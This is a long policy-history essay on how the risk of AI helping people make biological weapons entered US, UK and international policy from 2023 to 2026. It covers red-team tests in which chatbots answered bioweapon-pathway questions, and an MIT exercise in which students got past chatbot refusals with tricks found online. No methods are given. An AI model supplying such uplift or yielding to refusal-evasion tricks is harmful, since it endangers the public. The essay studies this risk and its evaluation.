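In spring 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, briefed White House officials on how AI might help people make dangerous viruses. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), he brought a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that might have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly. A chatbot had supplied the recipe. Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* dates the briefing to April and credits it with alerting officials to the danger.

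Press accounts differ on which chatbot it was. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a post on a chemist's blog, quotes further paragraphs of the Bloomberg article. According to these paragraphs, Anthropic's chatbot Claude suggested the pathogen, Anthropic let Casagrande brief the government, and Casagrande asked Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to buy the synthetic DNA. According to *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The New York Times, 2026), Esvelt himself consulted OpenAI's ChatGPT, filled the tubes and gave the box to a colleague.

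The box's contents were not infectious and would have needed skilled laboratory work. Chemjobber scornfully wrote that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak. That is a little unfair, because the box did show that someone could buy the pieces. But the buyer was a professional geneticist, so the purchase showed little about what a beginner could do. It exposed a weakness in the checks on DNA orders, which were voluntary long before chatbots existed.

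*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, reports that his company, Gryphon Scientific, had been working with AI developers since February. Anthropic had asked Gryphon to red-team its models. Casagrande's staff, who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, wrote several dozen questions covering the whole path to a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because a model's answers vary. The models answered almost all of the questions accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always.

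"At least some of the time" is a generous standard. If a model answers a question correctly one time in five, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. An expert can pick out the correct answer from the ten, but a beginner who asks once will probably get a wrong answer and may not realise it. The questions that the models nearly always answered correctly are therefore more worrying than the overall result. One team member's report is also more worrying. This former postdoctoral researcher on a dangerous virus said that the models could solve common laboratory problems at about postdoctoral level.

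Gryphon also tested versions that simulated how the models had performed several months or a year earlier. These did significantly worse on more than a dozen questions that the team asked 10,000 times. Casagrande took this as a sign that the next generation would make fewer mistakes, and wrote that a year earlier he would probably have judged the risk to be low. He acknowledged that the main gap was that nobody had yet run an experiment large enough to find out how much the models helped compared with other sources.

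### The Bellagio meeting

Helena, an organisation that sets up projects on global problems, began a six-month review of biological risks in January 2023 and consulted nearly 100 experts. It also brought together senior people from industry, government, think tanks and universities for two and a half days at the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Bellagio, Italy. *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* is the resulting chairperson's statement, by the physician Mark Dybul with contributions from participants. Many participants held government posts and attended on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks to them, so it is hard to know which governments heard the discussion.

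The Bellagio group's statement rested on expert opinion and a review of existing research and policy rather than an experiment, so it is useful mainly as a list of what specialists wanted. Dybul asked governments to set up task forces on AI at the highest executive level, and to fund and organise them in ways that protected them from undue influence. He wanted mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, and further work on the benchtop machines that let users make DNA themselves. He also said governments should consider controlling access to powerful AI models, perhaps by requiring companies to check who their customers are, and should look at legal liability for developers.

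Helena claims that the statement and the discussions around it influenced American executive orders, Senate testimony and reports for Britain's AI summit, but it does not identify any passage in them that came from the Bellagio meeting. Several groups were making similar proposals that year, and specialists had been calling for universal DNA screening since at least 2006, so it is hard to credit one meeting with the results.

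### One hour with chatbots

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described the best-known test of the year, an exercise in an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future". Esvelt conceived the study and drafted the paper, with help from GPT-4. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had one hour to see whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Each group shared one computer and could ask up to 25 questions of GPT-4, as well as use several other chatbots.

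Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pandemic viruses, explained how someone might make them from synthetic DNA, and given advice on obtaining materials and technical help. Two groups got around occasional refusals with tricks they found online, and the third encountered no refusals. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identify such agents.

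That conclusion goes well beyond what the exercise showed. Nobody attempted laboratory work, and the students ran out of time before they could ask a chatbot to walk them through a procedure. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one. They attributed this mainly to limited public knowledge about dangerous viruses rather than to weakness in the chatbots. They also described the work as a classroom exercise without detailed records, not a rigorous experiment.

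The largest gap was the lack of a control group of similar students given the same hour and only a search engine. The students who took part could also search the web on their own devices, so the result did not come from chatbots alone. Critics replied that the information was already public. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made a version of this argument in an assessment, which found that both novices and experts can cause biological harm without AI and that a novice can find information on the open internet.

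Soice and colleagues noted that the chatbots recommended the same published methods that an expert would. They were concerned that chatbots could point untrained people to methods they would not have known to look for. The concern was reasonable, but the exercise could not show how much difference the chatbots made. The result would have been alarming if students with only a search engine had needed a month to get as far, but unremarkable if they had also done it in 70 minutes. CSET also raised the possibility that people who had assumed biological weapons were beyond them might try to make one simply because they believed a chatbot had made it easier, whether or not it had.

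The paper proposed that outside specialists evaluate any new language model larger than GPT-3 before its public release. It also suggested removing the most dangerous publications from models' training data. A preliminary estimate put these at less than 1 per cent of the papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. This would avoid the old conflict between secrecy and open science, because researchers could still read the excluded papers. However, removing them would make the models less useful in virology, and would be less effective for a chatbot that can search the web.

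The exercise sounded stronger when others described it. Helena, describing what is clearly the same event, said a chatbot gave students step-by-step instructions in lay language, but the students had no time to request those instructions. Helena added that the students might have got the same results without AI, given more time and training.

### Two kinds of system, two kinds of remedy

Later in June, Jonas Sandbrink of Oxford published *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which introduced the term "biological design tools" and distinguished these tools from language models. He wrote that language models might let more people cause biological harm, while biological design tools might let experts cause worse harm. Many policy documents have used this distinction since. The only test he reported was an informal check of ChatGPT, and he called many of the risks speculative.

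Sandbrink thought that language models could teach people about dangerous subjects and help them plan and troubleshoot experiments, and that later systems might run laboratory robots with little human input. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, may have misunderstood a basic fact about one of his materials, and he failed at another task despite having the relevant protocols. Sandbrink thought a chatbot might have corrected the misunderstanding, since ChatGPT readily explained the point when he tried it in June 2023, and that a good AI laboratory assistant might have helped with the other task. He accepted that the cult had also failed for other reasons.

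Sandbrink also divided tacit knowledge into types, which makes it easier to see what a chatbot could supply. "Somatic" knowledge is physical, like a baker's feel for dough, and a chatbot can do little about it. "Weak" tacit knowledge could be written down but usually isn't, such as the fact that a recipe needs less water in a humid kitchen. "Communal" knowledge is spread among people with different specialities. He expected AI assistants to be able to supply some of the weak and communal kinds. On this view, AI could remove much of the tacit knowledge barrier and still leave a beginner stuck on the rest.

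His argument about design tools was more tentative. Some biologists believe that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and causing severe disease, and Sandbrink suggested that future tools might overcome it. He considered terrorism with such a pathogen unlikely, because few people would want to attempt it and the work would take great skill. But states might find biological weapons more attractive if design tools made them more predictable. The United States never included the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s in its war plans, because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed its own troops.

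The distinction was useful to policymakers because it connected each risk to people they could regulate. Only a few companies could afford to train a leading language model, so a government could ask them to have their models tested before release. Universities and companies often released design tools openly, and anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards. For these tools, Sandbrink put more emphasis on the point where a design becomes physical. He wanted governments to require DNA suppliers to screen orders, and he wanted better screening software because AI could design harmful proteins that did not resemble anything on existing lists.

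Liz Sherwood-Randall, President Biden's homeland security adviser, used similar terms in a May 2024 speech, *Countering Bio Terrorism in an Era of Technology Convergence*. She began her list of new risks with general-purpose language models, which she said might help larger numbers of people with less formal training. The speech shows that Sandbrink's way of describing the problem had become normal in government, though it doesn't prove that she took the idea from him.

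The two categories have become harder to distinguish, as Sandbrink expected. He thought language models trained on biological data might eventually become the most powerful design tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, now discusses protein and genomic language models, AI agents and automated laboratories alongside ordinary language models. It cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. With so many developers in so many countries, screening DNA orders still looks more practical than supervising every tool.

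### A forecast of two to three years

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee about the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had mentioned similar concerns in testimony to senators on 8 March, but Amodei gave a timeframe. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei* (2023), he said that current AI systems could supply some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, systems would be able to supply all the missing steps within two to three years, that is, between July 2025 and July 2026.

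His evidence was a six-month study Anthropic had conducted with biosecurity experts. He described it only in outline and offered senators private briefings. He said that Anthropic had already briefed several government officials and private research institutes, and that all of them had found the results disquieting.

Amodei claimed that some of the knowledge in question "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". If true, this directly answered the critics of the MIT exercise. It also went further than OpenAI, which had written in March about public information that was hard to find. The two claims may be compatible, because a model could combine scattered facts into advice that nobody had published in one place. But outsiders could not check Amodei's claim, because Anthropic, with good reason, did not publish the questions and answers. Casagrande's statement in December gave the claim some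 support with its example of a model solving problems that a researcher would usually learn about in the laboratory.

The date had a weaker basis. Amodei called it a straightforward extrapolation. He told senators that one could roughly measure an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it by their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one or two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. At the slowest of these rates, the product grows 32-fold in two years. At the fastest, it grows 8,000-fold in three. The range is very wide, and the product measures what goes into a model. Nobody knew how much growth it would take to fill in the missing steps, or whether growth alone would be enough. The forecast was a reasonable basis for preparing early, but a much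 weaker one for expecting the danger by a particular year. Researchers have since tested parts of the forecast.

Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported alarm among senators from both parties. According to The Washington Times (2023), Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, told the witnesses that several of them had put the timeline at two years and that it might be shorter. The reported remark did not include Amodei's upper figure of three years or his condition about safeguards.

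Amodei asked for tighter security for chips and trained models, mandatory testing of new models before release, and funding for research on how to test them. He wanted tests for national security risks, including biological ones, to come first, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, oversee the testing. He acknowledged that strict tests might slow AI development substantially. The rules would have applied to Anthropic too, though an established company might find them easier to meet than a new competitor would.

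Several of the warnings in 2023 drew on two small bodies of testing, so an official could easily have overestimated how much separate evidence there was. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was the main addition to them. Anthropic had hired Casagrande's company in February to red-team its models, so his work was probably at least part of the study behind Amodei's testimony. Esvelt supplied the materials for Casagrande's box and conceived the MIT exercise, which both Sandbrink and Helena then cited. Esvelt has also consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the New York Times.

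### What thirty experts disagreed about

In October, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published the most balanced account of the year, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 30 experts in AI, biosecurity, biology and technology governance, and discussed preliminary findings with them and others at an online workshop in August. They did not seek a consensus, and the recommendations are their own. They adapted Sandbrink's diagram of the two risks and added a third category, "automated science", for AI that carries out research steps such as planning experiments or controlling robots.

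Nearly all the experts thought that a malicious person could use a language model to learn how to cause harm with a biological agent, but they disagreed about how much it would help. Some thought the models added very little to an internet search, and pointed out that a beginner might not recognise a false answer. Others expected the models to bring a newcomer quickly to the level of an undergraduate or even a doctoral student. They also disagreed about how much tacit knowledge a model could supply and how much an attacker would need. Many of those with laboratory experience thought that making a pathogen would still take considerable resources and several kinds of expertise.

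Most of the warnings in 2023 concerned complete beginners. The interviews also raised the case of people trained in neighbouring fields of biology, which deserved more attention than it got in the public debate. These people may already have laboratory skills and access to equipment, and are better able to spot a model's mistakes. Carter and colleagues noted that someone with this training could find the information without AI, but that a language model might make it easier. There are fewer such people than beginners, but modest help might matter more to them.

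Experts were also cautious about design tools. Those who worked with protein design software told Carter and colleagues that 20 to 50 percent of its designs succeeded in the tasks it did best, and that users had to run experiments to find out which. Whole pathogens are far more complicated than single proteins. Scientists had the genome of the COVID-19 virus early in the pandemic but could not predict from it how the virus would spread or how severe the disease would be. Many of the experts shared Sandbrink's worry that AI-designed sequences could get past DNA screening, which they saw as a more immediate problem, but few were worried about automated science.

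Carter and colleagues wanted AI developers to widely adopt existing safeguards, including tests for dangerous capabilities and controls on access, and to study more difficult questions, such as who should be able to use design tools. They wanted governments to find faster ways to make national rules, legally require screening of DNA orders, and spend more on preparing for pandemics. They also proposed an international "AI-Bio Forum", where developers and biosecurity experts would agree on good practice. The forum would partly make up for the two groups' separation throughout the previous decade.

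Some of this advice spread quickly. InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC Scientific Advisory Body Proof of Concept* (2024) records that Nicole Wheeler, who co-wrote the report, presented findings from a 2023 report on governing AI in biology, apparently this one, to the scientists who simulated an advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention in Trieste. The Global Health Security Agenda, an international partnership on health threats, repeated two of the recommendations almost word for word in its *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). NTI went on to set up the forum. More than 25 people attended the first meeting, held online, including representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India and Nigeria. They decided what the forum should cover, how to organise it and what to do first.

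## How did governments respond, and when did attention become regular?

In July 2023, US officials asked AI companies for voluntary promises about risks that included biosecurity. Three months later, President Biden ordered companies to report on their most powerful models and told federal agencies to make research funding conditional on screening of synthetic DNA. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. By then, several governments and international groups were regularly working on AI and biology, and most of that work continued.

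### Promises and bills

In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test their systems before release, with independent experts doing part of the testing. The document names biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of the most significant risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes eight commitments and lists "bio" first among the national security concerns for red-teaming. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* describes the commitments as an immediate measure ahead of a longer-term push for legislation.

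These commitments were weak because no law backed them and they did not specify how dangerous a model had to be before a company must withhold it. They required little new from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already hired outside experts to test for biological risks. The benefit was that five other large developers publicly accepted the same duty.

That month Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced their two bills on AI and public health. The bills would have directed the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, a senior health official, to assess the risks of AI. Markey's office listed four organisations that endorsed the risk assessment bill, including NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science policy service, records no action on that bill after its introduction. The bill would have ordered government studies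 rather than set rules for AI developers, and Biden soon commissioned similar studies without waiting for Congress.

### The October order

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on 30 October, covered AI in general, including its effects on jobs, privacy and consumers. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* said readers might be surprised to find provisions on DNA in it. But biological weapons came up repeatedly in the parts on safety. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general model that could pose a serious risk to security. Its first example was a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

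One section of the order dealt only with these weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons", and commissioned two studies. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to tell the president which types of AI model presented a risk and how the government might regulate their training, release and use. The Defense Department had 120 days to hire the National Academies to study how AI could increase or reduce biological risks.

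The National Academies also had to consider the security implications of training AI on biological data that the government owned or paid for. This question mattered in practice because, as CSET noted, the government helps support some of the largest collections of DNA sequences and protein structures.

CSET asked whether officials would consult ordinary biologists as well as weapons specialists. It also asked how the experts would compare the risk with and without AI tools, since existing rules on dangerous research didn't adequately define a worrying level of risk. That was a fair objection, because a study can't measure what AI adds without an agreed baseline.

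### Screening as a condition of funding

The same section set out steps to turn synthesis screening from advice into a requirement. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had 180 days to write a framework for how suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA should check orders and customers. Agencies that fund the life sciences then had another 180 days to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work with industry on technical standards, and the Department of Homeland Security would test how well the screening worked and report on it every year.

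OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* came out on 29 April 2024, two days after the deadline. It also covered the benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

Biden could impose the rule without a new law because the government can attach conditions to its own grants. But this meant that only suppliers with federally funded customers, such as universities, had a good commercial reason to screen, since they would otherwise lose those customers. CSET expected the rule to reach most biological research but not a lone attacker without federal money, and thought that only legislation could close this gap.

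### A threshold a thousand times lower

The order also required companies to report on certain models to the government. Officials used the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training as a rough sign of how capable it might be. The general threshold for reporting was 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of DNA and proteins, it was 10²³, or one-thousandth as many.

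A report had to cover the company's training plans, its measures to protect the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. Until NIST had written guidance on testing, the results had to include those from any test of whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop biological weapons. The order did not give officials the power to block a release.

Biological models were much smaller, so a single threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have covered none of them. The ratio between the two thresholds therefore does not mean that officials thought biological models were a thousand times as dangerous. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examined nearly a hundred biological models and found one above 10²³. It was a protein model trained with about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly the scale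 of GPT-3, a language model three years older. Over a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

Epoch AI also found that the computing used to train biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year. At that rate, developers working at 10²² operations would reach the biological threshold in about a year. The largest model would have needed about 167 times as much computing to reach the general threshold, an increase that would take two to two and a half years. With the lower biological threshold, officials would therefore learn of the most advanced biological models about two years earlier.

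In practice they would probably have learned less. The one model over the threshold came from Tsinghua University and BioMap, a company based in China, and the US could not easily have made them report it. The lower threshold also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. Galactica, a language model built with more than 10²³ operations, was trained on protein and genetic databases, but the lower threshold probably didn't cover it because most of its training data was text. Even a model built with 10²⁵ operations could be trained on all seven billion or so known protein sequences and not be covered, if most of its data was text. Most of the biological models in the database were also free to download, so reporting them to the US government would not have affected who could use them.

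### One sentence at Bletchley

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened an international summit on AI safety. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They wrote that they were "especially concerned" about the risks of advanced AI in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. This is the declaration's only reference to biological risk, and it does not mention weapons.

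That sentence is a passing mention on the four levels of attention, but it was unusual because China and the United States both accepted it, along with India, Brazil, Nigeria and others. The declaration imposed no duties on anyone, so agreement was easier than in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), where a decision could create a permanent body with a budget. Its practical effect came from the promises to support an AI safety research network and to meet again in 2024, which led to a second declaration in Seoul that May.

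### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, according to the law-firm note *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). This ended the order's reporting thresholds, but several of its other products survived. Homeland Security had already published its report in June 2024, the National Academies finished their study in 2025, and the screening framework remained because OSTP had issued it as a separate document.

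On 5 May 2025 Trump signed another order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and kept its link to federal funding. The order is mainly about "gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or better able to spread, and it does not mention AI. It also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, including DNA screening, and for a proposal to Congress if the government needed new powers.

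The 90 days ended in August 2025 without a new framework. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) concluded that the May order had left the way forward uncertain. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained in a letter that more than 400 days had passed since the order and asked whether a replacement existed. For 18 months, laboratories and suppliers had only a framework that the government had said it would change.

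The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026 and is considerably stricter than the 2024 version, which relied largely on suppliers to vouch for their own screening. NTI explains that under the new policy, NIST must verify the software that checks orders and will test suppliers by acting as an adversary. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, and benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. Violations can lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years without new federal money, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

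Specialists welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to 王, but he doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall objected that the rules apply only in the United States. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Melissa Hopkins (2026) had argued in August that American rules might spread anyway, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. That seems plausible for large suppliers with customers in many countries, but less likely for a small supplier that has never sold to an American university.

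The screening rule was introduced in an order on AI and later continued under a policy on biological research. Specialists had wanted such a rule long before chatbots existed, so the case for it didn't depend on AI. That probably made it easier to keep than the reporting thresholds, which applied only to AI companies and were part of a policy that the new president had rejected as a whole.

### Work that no longer needed a warning

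Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. Both later changed their names, to the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but neither closed. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to establish the American centre in law. This would prevent a future president from abolishing it by order.

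Older bodies also took up the subject. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up in 2021, published a white paper on "AIxBio" in January 2024 and had issued policy options by April. The term had become common shorthand for the overlap between AI and biology and its risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security includes both publications on its *AIxBio* page, alongside its own work and links to other official documents.

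The centre also published a biosecurity guide to the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. On 17 December 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing on biosecurity "at the intersection of AI and biology", summarised in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025). The subcommittee's Republican chairman, John Joyce, praised AI's promise for patients and said the government must keep assessing whether existing safeguards were adequate. One member asked how AI could help find biosecurity risks. The subject now had its own hearing, whereas in 2023 senators had treated it as an alarming part of a wider debate about AI.

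NTI's forum for AI developers and biosecurity experts, now the AIxBio Global Forum, has issued a joint statement on the risks. NTI also publishes regular surveys of the field, whether or not a frightening experiment has recently drawn attention to it. One of these, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), covers the period up to the spring and describes the progress of biological AI tools as "steady, incremental".

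Several experts told Teran that the field had concentrated on testing AI models without first deciding how much risk was acceptable. A test might show how much a model improves beginners' answers, but officials cannot use that result to make a decision until people agree how much improvement is too much. The voluntary commitments of July 2023 also did not say how much risk was acceptable.

### Two days in Trieste

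The BWC still had no scientific body, so the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of 150 national and regional academies, ran a trial of one with the US National Academies and chose AI as its subject. The trial followed the hybrid design that many governments had come to favour by 2021, in which a large open group gathers information and a smaller group of experts then examines it. The open group met online on 14 November 2023. The smaller group met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024, with 38 participants from 32 countries.

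Some participants had worked on the problem for years, including vice-chairs Kavita Berger, who had co-chaired the 2014 study of big data, and Cédric Invernizzi, a co-author of the 2022 drug-discovery paper. After three briefings and a general discussion, the participants split into two groups. Each group considered how AI could help or harm both security and international cooperation in biology. The questions about cooperation reflected the treaty members' old dispute over access to technology.

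The InterAcademy Partnership reports that participants saw language models and biological design tools as highly relevant to the treaty and considered AI-assisted protein design an immediate concern. They suggested that a temporary group of specialists study it further. They also wanted regular reviews of new developments and a primer to explain to governments what AI tools can do.

They were equally clear that a digital design still needed a laboratory, equipment and skilled people, that protein design tools could not design anything as complex as a virus, and that nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. The group also qualified the early forecasts that robots would remove the need for skill. Robots may reduce the need for skill at the bench, but some scientists need new skills to program and maintain them.

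This was far more detailed than the summary of the treaty's 2019 session on AI. It shows that a scientific body of this design could produce useful work on AI in two days. It is weaker evidence that governments would allow it, because the participants came by invitation, spoke without attribution and made no formal recommendations, and so avoided the arguments that had stopped the treaty's members.

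### New money in 2026

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use advanced AI to strengthen Britain's defences against biological threats (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). Its first tasks are to detect new threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government calls it the first organisation in the world dedicated to AI biosecurity.

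The government is providing £100 million of the headline figure of up to £300 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are providing the rest, mostly as computing, credits to use their models and technical support. The companies set their own prices, so the credits may cost them much less than their stated value. Even so, the government's share alone is many times the BWC's annual budget of about $2 million.

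The laboratory also has a different purpose from most earlier policy. The 2023 order mainly aimed to find and limit dangerous uses of AI, while the laboratory is meant to use AI for defence. This is useful against both natural and deliberate outbreaks, even without an exact estimate of how much AI helps attackers. But the arrangement makes a government biosecurity body partly dependent on two companies whose products are among the reasons it exists. Britain's AI Security Institute still tests models separately, which reduces that concern but doesn't remove it.

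In the United States, the most important proposals would extend DNA screening to everyone. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act on 4 February 2026, and the House has a similar bipartisan bill. According to Teran, some analysts doubt the Senate bill's approach because it relies on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, which AI designs may not resemble. They would prefer screening that predicts what a sequence does.

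An open letter on 3 June supported mandatory screening and record-keeping for DNA synthesis orders. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials among the signatories. The Office of Senator Ossoff also names executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI. The AI executives had an interest in the outcome, because screening places the burden on DNA suppliers instead of AI developers. But according to NTI, major American suppliers have endorsed legislation too, partly because companies that screen orders now have to compete with companies that don't.

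Neither bill had become law by early December. NTI hopes Congress will combine them early in its next term, which starts in January 2027.

### Counting the documents

The Johns Hopkins page gives a rough measure of the growth. The centre chooses what to list, so the measure does not depend on search terms. The table counts the centre's own policy papers, publications, testimony and news items by year, and separately counts the official documents the page links to.

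| Year | The centre's own items | Official documents linked |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2022 | None listed | None listed |
| 2023 (from 30 October) | 2 | 3 |
| 2024 | 14 | 11 |
| 2025 | 7 | 1 |
| 2026 (to 3 June) | 6 | 0 |

The first row is empty because the centre was listing its own recent work, not because nobody was writing about AI and biology. The earliest item on the page dates from 30 October 2023, so the reports of 2017 to 2021 are missing. Counting publications from that earlier period would require a publication database and a broad set of search terms, including "big data", "bioinformatics" and "convergence". Searching only for "artificial intelligence" would exaggerate the growth in attention, because part of the apparent growth came from a change in vocabulary.

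The rise from two items to 14 is also misleading, because the first figure covers only about two months. The centre produced roughly one item a month in late 2023, slightly more than one a month in 2024, about one every two months in 2025, and slightly more than one a month again in early 2026. With numbers this small, a few papers could change the pattern, but it looks more like steady work with a dip in 2025 than a continuing surge.

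The 2024 total also counts some work twice, since it includes both a preprint and a separate summary of it, and both a policy response and the news item announcing it. The 2026 figure includes one undated publication because it is listed between items from March and June of that year. The column of official documents is even less reliable for recent years, probably because someone stopped updating the links. It has nothing for 2026, and it omits the 2025 AI Action Plan, even though the centre wrote a guide to it.

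Eight of the 14 items from 2024 are responses to official bodies or announcements of such responses. NIST, the Department of Energy, the American AI safety institute, the biotechnology commission and a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications published proposals or asked for comments on AI that year. Officials, whose attention specialists had been trying to get in 2023, were now asking for more advice than one centre could easily supply.

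### When the change came

Passing mentions of AI in biosecurity policy go back at least to 2014, and dedicated reports to 2017, but both remained uncommon until 2023. Standing programmes and official rules then followed almost together. Biden ordered the screening rule and the reporting thresholds in October 2023, the testing institutes started work over the following months, and the framework came out in April 2024.

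The best date for the start of regular attention is 2024. That year, several agencies consulted the public on related questions, the biotechnology commission published policy options, and scientists in Trieste rehearsed the work of a treaty body. This range of activity is better evidence of regular attention than a presidential order alone, which could have been a brief reaction to ChatGPT and the warnings that followed. Much of it was under way before the American election was decided that November.

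The new administration revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but put biosecurity into its own policies, and members of both parties sponsored legislation. This suggests that government attention to the issue did not depend on the order.

Official rules took longer to become dependable. The reporting thresholds applied to companies for less than 15 months. The first screening framework spent longer under revision than as settled policy, and its replacement will not take full effect until October 2027, four years after Biden ordered the original.

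## What drove the growth of attention?

There are at least six plausible explanations for why AI and biology became a regular subject of policy between 2022 and 2024. AI systems improved. Striking demonstrations made the danger easy to picture. COVID-19 had made the threat of a pandemic easier to believe. A wealthy foundation had paid for a network of experts, some of whom worked in government. AI companies gained from talk about future dangers. And officials who were already writing AI policy needed concrete risks to put in it. Several of these explanations can be true at once, so we should ask how well each fits the timing, what else we would expect to see if it were right, and whether any documents support it.

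### Problems, proposals and politics

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments take up some subjects and ignore others that are just as well known. He described three "streams". The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to think the government should address. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists may work on for years whether or not anyone in power is interested. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and changes of staff. Kingdon thought that the streams run largely independently, and that governments tend to act when someone joins all three during a short "policy window". Specialists with a favourite proposal therefore look for a problem to attach it to.

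Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, later defined focusing events as sudden, fairly rare events that cause or could cause harm, and that the public learns of at about the same time as officials. Officials therefore cannot easily keep the subject off the agenda.

In March 2022 the drug-discovery paper added a vivid example to the problem stream. The policy stream already included several proposals, such as universal screening of DNA orders. But there was no major political effort to control AI models, so the officials who called Sean Ekins had little to connect his example to. The release of ChatGPT led to such an effort. It fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly, because it hurt nobody and had no particular connection with biology, but the public and most officials learned of it at the same time. By the summer of 2023 the White House and Congress were both working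 on AI policy. An executive order on AI then made DNA screening, by that time a proposal at least 17 years old, a condition of federal funding.

Kingdon's scheme is easy to apply after the fact, because nearly any story includes a problem, a proposal and some politics. The contrast between 2022 and 2023 does support one part of it, the claim that a well-publicised problem is not enough by itself to draw policy attention. This does not explain why biology, among the dangers people associated with AI, drew so much attention in 2023.

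### Better systems, and demonstrations of them

The simplest explanation is that officials paid more attention because AI could do more. Before late 2022, the public had no general AI system that would discuss laboratory problems in ordinary language and at whatever level the user needed. Rocco Casagrande's tests suggested that models had improved markedly within a year. The timing also fits, since the surge in attention came months after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

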